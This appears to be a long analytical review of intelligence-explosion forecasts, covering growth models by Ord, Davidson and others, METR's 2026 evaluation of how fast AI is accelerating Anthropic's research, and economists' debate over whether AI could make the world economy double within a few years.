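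Growth becomes infinite by a finite date only if the rounds shrink fast enough. If they take two years, one year, eight months, six months and so on, with the nth round taking 2/n years, their total length has no limit, so growth never becomes infinite. Yet a million rounds would take only about 29 years. The difference between infinite and enormous growth may hardly matter to people living through the change. Ord makes a related point about safety, that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into every year.

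How short a round can be depends on which part of AI is improving. AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. A better method for training a large model takes months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The quickest kinds of improvement probably run out soon if nothing else changes, because a better scaffold can improve the same model's performance only up to a limit. Ord therefore expects some minimum generation time and describes an explosion in four stages.

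| Stage | What sets the pace | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Human research | The speed at which people work | Exponential |
| Growing automation | Rounds get shorter as machines take over | Faster than exponential |
| Full automation | The shortest round that machines can manage | Exponential, but much steeper |
| Saturation | Little room for improvement is left | Slows and levels off |

The third stage is exponential only if each round improves AI by the same proportion. If each round added the same amount instead, growth would become linear.

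Several limits could bring about the last stage. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments and couldn't predict chaotic systems. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network far short of the best possible algorithm. AI might also lack training data in fields where people have written little down. A weakness in the AI that started the process could even stop growth before it reaches any of these limits. Explosions with different starting points might therefore end at very different levels, and none need end in anything like omniscience.

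Ord's result also limits what forecasters can learn from early measurements. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continues, it never reaches infinity in finite time. Returns above 1 over a few years are evidence for an explosion, but they can't confirm one, because returns may change later. To judge how far the acceleration can go, forecasters also need to know how long each round takes and what keeps it from getting shorter. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times.

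### Davidson's 2023 model and its successors

Davidson's model came before most of this work and covered more of the economy. It forecast spending on AI, the power of chips per dollar and the efficiency of algorithms, which together determine effective compute. It also accounted for AI speeding up research on chips and algorithms. Davidson guessed that training an AGI would take about 10³⁶ operations with the algorithms of 2020, and that training AI able to do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times fewer. He defined the length of the takeoff as the time needed to cross that gap.

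He expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year during this period, and perhaps a hundredfold. Crossing the gap would take 5.7 years at the lower rate and two years at the higher, so his best guess of about three years implies average growth of roughly 22-fold a year. In his simulations, AI's own contribution to research shortened the takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

The size of the gap was mostly guesswork. The human brain has roughly three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's, which suggests that ten times the training computation might be enough to go from doing a fifth of human tasks to doing all of them. But machines have unusual strengths, such as memory and tirelessness, so they could do the easiest fifth long before the rest. Machines may already have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, most of them in farming, using methods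 that were far from able to do every task.

Davidson gave these probabilities for the length of the takeoff, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100.

| Version | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| His best guess | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| AGI needs only about 10³¹ operations | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Best guess, but counting only tasks in AI research | 10% | 30% | 70% |

The last row is slower because Davidson expected AI research to be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. By the time AI could do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it would already be doing more than 20% of AI research, so research would already be moving fast when the general takeoff began. He estimated that automating 20% of research tasks would speed up AI progress about 1.3 times, and automating 40% about 1.8 times. These figures are slightly above the simple bounds of 1.25 and 1.67, which is possible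 because his model lets some tasks partly replace others.

The model's dates now look too late. Its main scenario reached AGI in about 2043, and Davidson guessed that investors would recognize AI's importance around 2034, but they had clearly done so by 2026. He also argued that the easier AGI is to build, the shorter the takeoff will be, because there is less room for a large gap between partial and full automation. By that reasoning, the faster progress since 2023 is a reason to expect a takeoff of less than three years.

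Davidson's later work, much of it at the research organisation Forethought, is mostly about whether better software alone could cause an explosion. In 2025 he and Daniel Eth considered what would happen if AI fully automated research on AI software while the number of chips stayed fixed. This leaves out the growth in spending and hardware that drove much of the earlier model. They also considered AI that shortens its own training runs, which would keep reducing the time between AI generations until the runs reached some minimum length.

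In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden then estimated how large such an explosion could become. Their answer depends heavily on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, a figure they based on interviews about how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become. In a discussion of the paper, one of them agreed with a critic that the true uncertainty is far wider than the simulations allowed, and that a wider range would raise the estimated probability of very dramatic explosions.

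*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) brings the rest of the economy back into the model. Progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation advances fast enough. Davidson's newer models start from a different point and measure a different outcome, so they don't provide a better estimate to replace the figure of three years.

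William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI grows more than 500 times as fast. Once the two are about equal, AI would account for most of the growth in their total, and they think a century's worth of technological progress would probably follow in less than a decade.

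*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that training computation grows about 4.5-fold a year and that better algorithms add a threefold gain each year. Improvements after the main training run add roughly another threefold, according to an informal estimate by Anthropic. The paper concludes that, together, these make AI improve as if training computation grew more than 30-fold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold gap would take about 2.7 years to cross. So if the gap is as small as Davidson thought, AI could cross it quickly even without speeding up its own development.

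### What the models leave out

| Model | Main omission | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Growth equation with AI labour | AI that becomes more intelligent, rather than just cheaper to run | Makes progress look too slow |
| Whitfill and Wu | Growth in the number of chips | Makes progress look too slow |
| Tadepalli | Computation for experiments and for training new models | Makes an explosion look too likely |
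| Ord | Estimates of how long real rounds take | Gives the shape of growth but no dates |
| Davidson's 2023 model | A new method that makes the old computing requirements irrelevant | Makes a sudden jump look too unlikely |

Tadepalli's omission may be the most serious for current forecasts. The 49% figure measures only whether AI's thinking can replace people's thinking. If research also needs large experiments in nearly fixed proportions, as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests, an explosion from software alone is much less likely. If companies keep buying chips as fast as they do now, chip supply will limit research less than any model with a fixed supply implies, but progress will then depend on how fast factories and power stations can grow.

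Most of the models also describe AI's ability with one or two numbers. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could become extremely good at a narrow set of skills, such as raising scores on the benchmarks that AI researchers use, without improving much at other work. The loop would slow down if research needs the missing skills. Otherwise, AI could improve explosively in the laboratory while remaining a poor manager, nurse or builder. Ord likewise doubts that even unlimited effective compute would let today's methods master fields where nobody can score answers cleanly. In that case, the software models would correctly predict an explosion in AI research but be of little help in predicting when the world economy would start to double every year or two.

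## Evidence from 2026 on AI speeding up AI research

Only AI companies have the figures needed to measure the strength of the loop between better AI and faster AI research. In August 2026 Anthropic let outside evaluators from METR see some of these figures. They spent about eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at the company, and METR published its conclusions on 5 November. The assessment is the most detailed public evidence so far of the loop's strength, although Anthropic removed most of the material that had persuaded the evaluators.

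### Twice the earlier pace

METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. It saw scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR never asked to try those models.

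Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Accounts of the finding compare the new pace with different earlier periods. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026) compare the new pace with that of "a year earlier" in their Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and Cotra's article on the findings compares it with the previous twelve months. Both would be stronger claims than METR's if progress was already speeding up during 2025, because the pace just before October would then have been above the baseline average. METR also said that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

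The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied the assumptions about how difficulty is spread across tasks, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A result of 1.1 would mean Anthropic made about 13 months of ordinary progress in a year, while 2.9 would mean almost three years.

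Including other developers' models in the calculation lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of it, but thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more of them with AI. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI still couldn't make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

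### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. It removed METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying these could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

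Outsiders can fit other lines to the AECI graph and compare it with Epoch AI's scores for public models, but they can't check the 80% figure or METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers that finding significant. Being unable to check it is a serious gap, because a shortage of computation for experiments is the main reason to doubt that automated research would lead to runaway progress.

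Anthropic's August risk report doesn't fit well with the natural suspicion that the company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, wanted its progress to look fast. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

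METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's independence had some limits. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between safety and capabilities. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of METR's team during the project. That person declined the offer, and METR said a colleague had reviewed their work.

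### Cotra's estimate of the gain in labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. The day after METR released its report, Cotra (2026) estimated the size of this productivity gain in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report.

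| Step | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From overall progress to algorithms | Training computation grows no faster than before | Algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast |
| From algorithms to labour | Labour and computation for experiments matter equally | Researchers do 4 to 9 times as much |
| From the start of the speed-up to now | Ideas get harder to find, and human staff grow at the old rate | About 10 times as much |

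The first step separates the two parts of effective compute, training computation and algorithmic efficiency. If total growth doubles while computation contributes the same amount as before, algorithms have to supply the rest. That is three times their earlier contribution if they used to supply half of the growth, and 2.5 times if they used to supply two-thirds. Cotra extends the range down to 2 because the speed-up may be smaller than METR thinks, or AI may have caused less of it.

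In the second step, Cotra assumes that research output rises with the square root of labour, so doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. The result is very sensitive to this assumption. If output rose with labour to the power of 0.3 instead of 0.5, doubling it would take about 10 times the labour and tripling it about 39 times. If labour were such a poor substitute for computation that unlimited labour could at most double output, a threefold gain in algorithms would be impossible without more computation.

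The last step is the least certain. A faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain that pace. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year and now improves 2.5 times as fast, and each doubling needs 1.4 times as much research as the last. Researchers would need to do about six times as much research as they did without AI at the start, and about eleven times as much four months later.

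Cotra uses "ten times as much labour" to mean that every researcher effectively has ten days for each day that passes, for reading and thinking as well as programming. Ten times as many people would get in one another's way, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring any number of people.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal emoji polls on Slack in October, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly close, but it is weak confirmation because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra's own estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

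### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic has also published a figure that doesn't depend on how productive people feel. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the company's figures are also unaudited and came out days after it filed to go public.

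METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated how much an eightfold increase in code would raise overall research output. In the simplest version, Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI doesn't help with anything else. Research output then rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

This hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ.

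| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.1 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will move their time elsewhere as coding gets faster. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI had sped up coding enormously, which would also free up a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time on it, and a smaller speed-up per hour is enough. The two effects almost cancel out. Anthropic could also use the table to estimate σ by measuring how much time its researchers spend coding.

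The quality of the code matters more. AI may write more lines than a person would for the same function. In an early-2025 METR trial that randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code when they could use it. People also build things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for monitoring a long experiment. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it is worthless, the eightfold increase shrinks to 2.7-fold and the gain in research to about 1.6 times. Kwa's own central estimate is 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

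Kwa's figure of 2.5 is for the spring and covers only code, while Cotra's 10 is for the autumn and covers all research work. These differences don't easily explain the gap. If half of research is coding, the speed-ups on coding and on everything else have to multiply to 100 for the total gain to be tenfold. Even if researchers produced ten times as much useful code, they would also have to think, plan and interpret results ten times as fast. This is a good reason to suspect that 10 is too high, or that doubling the pace takes less labour than Cotra assumes.

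Experts also disagree widely about how much labour a doubling would take. Kwa uses a rule suggested by Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55, so doubling it takes about 3.5 times the labour. This is below Cotra's range mainly because Kwa's figure is for doubling the pace of research itself, while Cotra's is for doubling overall progress, which also comes from more training computation. Anthropic said in April that its staff reported a fourfold gain, and that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that gain, or about 40-fold. By Anthropic's estimate, even a true 12-fold gain in October would have left overall progress well short of doubling.

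### How far to trust staff surveys

METR had criticised Anthropic's use of surveys well before the emoji polls. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of its staff about using Claude. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions could have influenced the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence that came out later.

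The review also identified a more basic problem. Anthropic had asked whether AI could replace its researchers but had given little attention to the possibility that AI would greatly speed them up first.

People are poor judges of their own productivity. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a separate METR survey (2026), people reported working three times as fast with AI but estimated that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The gap may exist because they now finish many tasks that weren't worth doing before. Reducing Anthropic's 12 by a similar proportion would give roughly 6 to 8.

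In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt argued that a fourfold gain, taken literally, would mean Anthropic could lose all its AI tools and be no worse off if its technical staff worked four times as fast. In April he thought this was very unlikely. He had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

### The case for full automation in 2027

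The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week of METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. The estimate takes into account that METR attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The group's scenario, *AI 2027*, has AI reaching this level of help five months later than this estimate does. Yet when the group graded the scenario in February, AI's help with research was one of the things furthest behind schedule.

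All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down. They mean a system that a company would rather rely on alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the member who expected it soonest, gave even odds that one would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

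| What they extrapolated | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| The labour gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Levels of automation across Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| The research speed-up gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, using only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

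The dates are fairly close together but not independent, because nearly all the methods rely on METR's estimate or data from Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd also extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would be leading research there by mid-2027.

The February date needs the most caution. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November. Keeping only the simulations that reached it treats a very uncertain estimate as a fact. If the model's 4% was reasonable, and METR's findings are ten times as likely with a real speed-up as without one, the chance that the speed-up is real is still only about 30%. Lifland and colleagues mostly conclude that the model was wrong, and they may be right, since it was based on less direct evidence than METR's findings were. When they also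 required AI's speed-up to have been only 1.2 times in May, the simulations reached the milestone later.

### Early automation without an explosion

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon fully automate AI research. He changed his mind only moderately about whether progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

He divides the loop into three stages and asks how much METR's report says about each.

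| Stage | Davidson's view now | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI supplies more research labour | Much stronger than he thought | A moderate rise in the index came with a large rise in labour |
| More labour increases total research effort | Stronger, but a shortage of computation could still hold it back | Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in computation |
| More effort produces better AI | A little stronger | Some recent progress was simply easier than before |

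METR's evidence counts against the view that research can't speed up at all unless computation does. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen with ten or a hundred times today's labour, where Davidson has always thought a shortage of computation was most likely to matter. Some algorithms may also work only in larger models, so researchers couldn't find them without ever-larger training runs.

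His argument implies that if AI isn't the reason for the faster progress, something else made progress easier, so a given amount of research now produces more progress than people thought. Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up, including sceptics, therefore has to raise their estimate of some part of the loop, unless the speedup came from something temporary.

A rough calculation supports his caution about an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold is a 15% gain in research productivity for each point on the Epoch index. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in March and a 12-fold gain in October. Assuming its recent pace, Anthropic's index rose about 17 points over those seven months, so the reported gain grew by about 7% per point. Anthropic's index isn't identical to Epoch AI's, and the two staff polls may not be comparable. But even if the staff's enthusiastic reports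 are accurate, productivity doesn't seem to be growing fast enough per point to meet the threshold.

Davidson thinks that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion, and that people aren't prepared for that either.

### The Mythos jump

Some of the measured acceleration could be a one-off gain. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first of a new line of models above its Opus models, and it scored far above the earlier trend. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year and a new kind of model adds 8 points once. The index would rise 23 points that year, about 1.5 times the usual pace, even though research had not sped up.

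The results of Anthropic's first attempts to measure the acceleration depend heavily on where the new trend begins. In April it calculated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 if the change began with Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.3 if it began one model later. It also said that the advances it could identify behind the acceleration were made by people, without significant help from AI.

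Later models have weakened the case that there was only a one-time jump, not a lasting change. Mowshowitz thinks a jump could still explain the results from public models, but not once the internal models that METR included are added. Adding those models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. METR also found that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible.

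A jump and a lasting change may both have happened. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (November 2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper line, which fitted the data quite well. The new line was about 1.6 times as steep as the old one. But if Mythos itself had caused the faster progress, the change should have come after a delay, while researchers learned to use it and trained new models. When dprkay allowed ten weeks for this, the slope was still about 1.7 times the old one. dprkay tentatively thinks progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently, though the graph has so few points that the whole pattern could be noise.

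### A speed-up that OpenAI had first

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, offers a different explanation in a comment on METR's report. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may be the same one, arriving a year later. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up. If AI had since added a second doubling, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as they originally did, but each company seems to have doubled its pace only once.

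This fits METR's own finding that the acceleration is only 1.4 times when other developers are included. It also fits the time horizons of public models. When the index has risen steadily, time horizons have usually doubled at regular intervals, so if the leading models' scores were rising twice as fast, their time horizons should double in about half the time. But the doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November was no shorter than METR's January estimate for the period since 2024. This rough comparison shows no sign of a second doubling in speed.

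METR can partly answer this. It accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, and credits AI mainly with keeping progress fast a year later. Reinforcement learning's growing share of training computation could explain a temporary burst, but that share can't keep rising. However, Anthropic redacted the evidence for METR's answer. On the public evidence, the late arrival of reinforcement learning explains the timing of the speed-up at least as well as AI assistance does.

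### What to measure next

The next year of index scores should help distinguish between some of these explanations, unless Anthropic deliberately slows down. Its models have recently gained about 29 points a year, up from about 15.

| Explanation | Expected gain over the next year |
|---|---|
| A one-off jump from a new line of models | Back to about 15 points |
| Reinforcement learning arriving late | About 29 points at first, then less as its growth slows |
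| AI help that stays at its present level | Less than 29 points, as ideas get harder to find |
| AI help that keeps growing | At least 29 points |
| A loop that sustains its own acceleration | Well above 29 points, even without faster growth in computation or staff |

The index may not show an explosion clearly, because models already get most of the questions right on some of its benchmarks. dprkay also suspects that the index tends to produce straight lines, because people keep designing new benchmarks to suit the latest models.

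Public scores for OpenAI's models could provide another test. OpenAI's researchers also have powerful coding agents, so if such agents caused Anthropic's speed-up, OpenAI's models should show a second speed-up of about the same size. If OpenAI stays on its 2024 trend while Anthropic keeps its new one, nostalgebraist's explanation will look much more plausible.

Only the companies can measure the gain in labour properly. METR wanted to run another trial that withheld AI from some developers, but too many of them refused to work without it. A company could still give randomly chosen teams its newest internal model a month before other teams and compare the research the two groups complete. This would measure only the gain from one model to the next, but that gain determines whether the loop is getting stronger. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether the gain per index point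 was approaching the 15% threshold.

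## How fast capable AI could change the economy

AI could improve explosively inside a few data centres, but the world economy can't double every year or two unless much besides software also speeds up. Growth economists disagree about whether AI that can do most human work would lead to growth that fast. Both sides use similar equations, and much of their disagreement is about which work machines still couldn't do, and for how long.

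### Labour that companies can build

Today, companies can add machines quickly but not people. A firm that doubles its machines without hiring anyone gets less than twice the output, because nobody is free to run the new ones. AI that could do all work would remove this limit. Companies could build labour just as they build machines, and use the extra output to build more of both.

The speed of this loop depends on how much an artificial worker costs and how much it produces. Suppose each one does $50,000 worth of work a year after running costs, and the owners spend all the proceeds on more of them. If a new one costs $50,000, their number doubles every year. If it costs $500,000, their number grows by 10% a year. This calculation leaves out wear and tear and assumes that the work keeps its value as the artificial workforce grows.

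Chip prices in 2026 give some idea of the incentive. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd put the rent of an H100, a widely used AI chip, at about $2 an hour, and a typical American white-collar wage at about $50. A chip that could run even one AI worker as good as a person would earn 25 times its rent, so Todd expects rents to rise towards wages if such AI arrives. Rents had been falling by about 30% a year but rose 30% in the four months before the article. Todd couldn't tell whether this was the start of a trend.

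*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives reasons why AI could speed up growth about tenfold, roughly as the Industrial Revolution did. One is increasing returns. Twice as many factories and workers can make twice as many goods, and the extra workers also invent things that every factory can use, so output more than doubles. Another is that the AI workforce could grow much faster than the human population.

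The third reason is that automation itself raises output, so output grows very fast while rapid automation is under way. The fourfold gain from unlimited cognitive labour in Davidson's model would add 32% a year to output if it arrived over five years, but less than 5% a year if it took thirty.

Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth. They found none decisive, but still thought high confidence in such growth was unwarranted, partly because land, energy and capital are hard to accumulate quickly.

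### Growth over the very long run

More output has led to more labour before. For most of history, people who grew more food had more surviving children, so the population rose while living standards hardly changed. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) combines this with the assumption that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something useful. Twice as many people then improve technology twice as fast, so the population's growth rate is proportional to its size. If a population of 200 million grows by 0.05% a year, one of 400 million grows by 0.1%, and each doubling takes half as long as the last.

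Kremer found that this matched estimates of world population from a million years ago until about the 1960s. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the regions that could support more people generally had better technology. Eurasia was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia, and then Tasmania.

A quantity whose growth rate rises with its size would become infinite by a finite date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to population data and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. By 2026, the world had about eight billion people, and its population growth rate had been falling for half a century. As people grew richer, they had fewer children, so extra output no longer led to more inventors. Artificial workers could restore this link between output and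 invention, because their owners would want more of them as long as they paid for themselves.

Critics doubt that past growth accelerated so smoothly. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that population figures for ancient times are largely guesswork, so they can't show whether growth accelerated steadily or in a few separate jumps, such as those that came with farming and then industry. If it came in jumps, we know from history that growth can change greatly, but we have little idea how soon it will do so again.

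Even if Kremer was right, his model doesn't imply a very short interval. Starting from today's pace of growth, the interval is about 18 years if each doubling takes half as long as the last. An interval of a few years would require AI labour to grow much faster than the human population ever did through this loop.

Growth in rich countries has been steady since then. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones notes that the US growth rate has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, cars and computers spread. Jones still thinks AI could well break the pattern, but expects growth to accelerate slowly.

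### Weak links

Jones's main reason is that most products need many different kinds of work. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate and what to do with the answer. Jones calls the slow tasks "weak links" because they limit how much the whole process can produce.

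Weak links also become more expensive. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that playing a string quartet takes as many people and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day, but the players' pay has to keep up with wages elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. As people spend a growing share of their money on whatever improves slowest, that work has more influence on overall economic growth.

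Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much output would rise if machines did some tasks infinitely well:

gain in output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that now pays for those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2% of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less at their preferred value of 0.3. They use half of all paid work as a rough stand-in for all cognitive work, and doing that half infinitely well would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

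These results look surprisingly low partly because the formula holds the amount of all other work fixed, as if the accountants and programmers whom AI replaces stopped working. If they and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be 1/(1 − s) times larger. The table compares both cases with the simple bound for AI research, 1/(1 − s), applied here to the whole economy.

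| Share of the economy's work that AI does | σ = 0.3, other work unchanged | Simple bound, 1/(1 − s) | σ = 0.3, freed workers move to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 720 times |

For the next few years, the actual gain will probably fall between the outer columns, since an accountant can't quickly become a good nurse or electrician. In every column, most of the gain comes near the end. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies output by at least as much as the first 90% did.

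### How a bottleneck can shorten the interval

A bottleneck can delay AI's large impact by more than it delays the transformed world, because the gains come late. Suppose that AI takes over another 5% of the economy's work each year and does it infinitely well, so it can do all of it after 20 years. Suppose also that other work stays unchanged and nothing else makes the economy grow. The table uses three values of σ that Jones and Tonetti tried when checking their historical results.

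| σ | Output is 10% higher after | First two-year doubling starts after | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 years | 16 years | 14.2 years |
| 0.3 | 4 years | 17.5 years | 13.5 years |
| 0.1 | 11.5 years | 18 years | 6.5 years |

At σ = 0.1, AI has to take over more than half of all work before output rises by 10%. An economist in year ten might reasonably conclude that AI had disappointed, yet eight years later output would begin a doubling that takes only two years. If AI took over 10% of the work each year, the interval would shrink to a little over two years at σ = 0.1 and to about five years at the other values.

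All this depends on AI eventually doing the last tasks. If 5% of the work always needs people and σ is 0.3, output rises only 3.6-fold in total, and in this example it never doubles within two years. Jones and Tonetti suggest that comforting a dementia patient through a confused night or running a kindergarten could need people for decades. In their model, growth then falls towards the rate at which people get better at their work, which they assume is 0.5% a year.

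If the economists' objection is right, we should expect AI to have little effect on GDP for some time, but it doesn't follow that the change will be slow once it begins.

### From past automation to future growth

Jones and Tonetti use past automation in the United States to estimate how fast the last tasks will be automated. Each year, machines have improved at their tasks by at least three percentage points more than people have at theirs. Most of the gain from automating a task therefore comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of the later growth in business productivity would not have happened.

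They simulate the future with two sets of numbers, one from American business as a whole and one from the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast.

| | Like business as a whole | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2040 | Only slightly above 2% | Nearly 10% |
| Later growth | About 2.5% in 2075 | Infinite income before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

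The second simulation starts in 2020. Income is about 10% above its old trend within four or five years, and starts to double every two years in roughly the mid-2050s. By Christiano's definitions, the interval is about three decades, even though the model ends in an explosion.

Davidson's 2023 model gives a much shorter interval. In its median results, the doubling time of world output is 21 years a decade before AI can do all cognitive tasks, 8.4 years five years before, and 2.4 years two years before. If these medians are treated as a single path, the interval is roughly two years. The two models differ mainly in how fast AI automates tasks. Jones and Tonetti base that pace on decades of American data, while Davidson bases it on how quickly developers add computation and improve algorithms. Each result follows mostly from the pace put into the model, so neither is independent evidence about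 the interval.

The historical pace of automation is uncertain too. No statistics agency records which tasks companies automated in a given year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool for estimates, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate was half the estimated rate, the lower bound on machines' advantage over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

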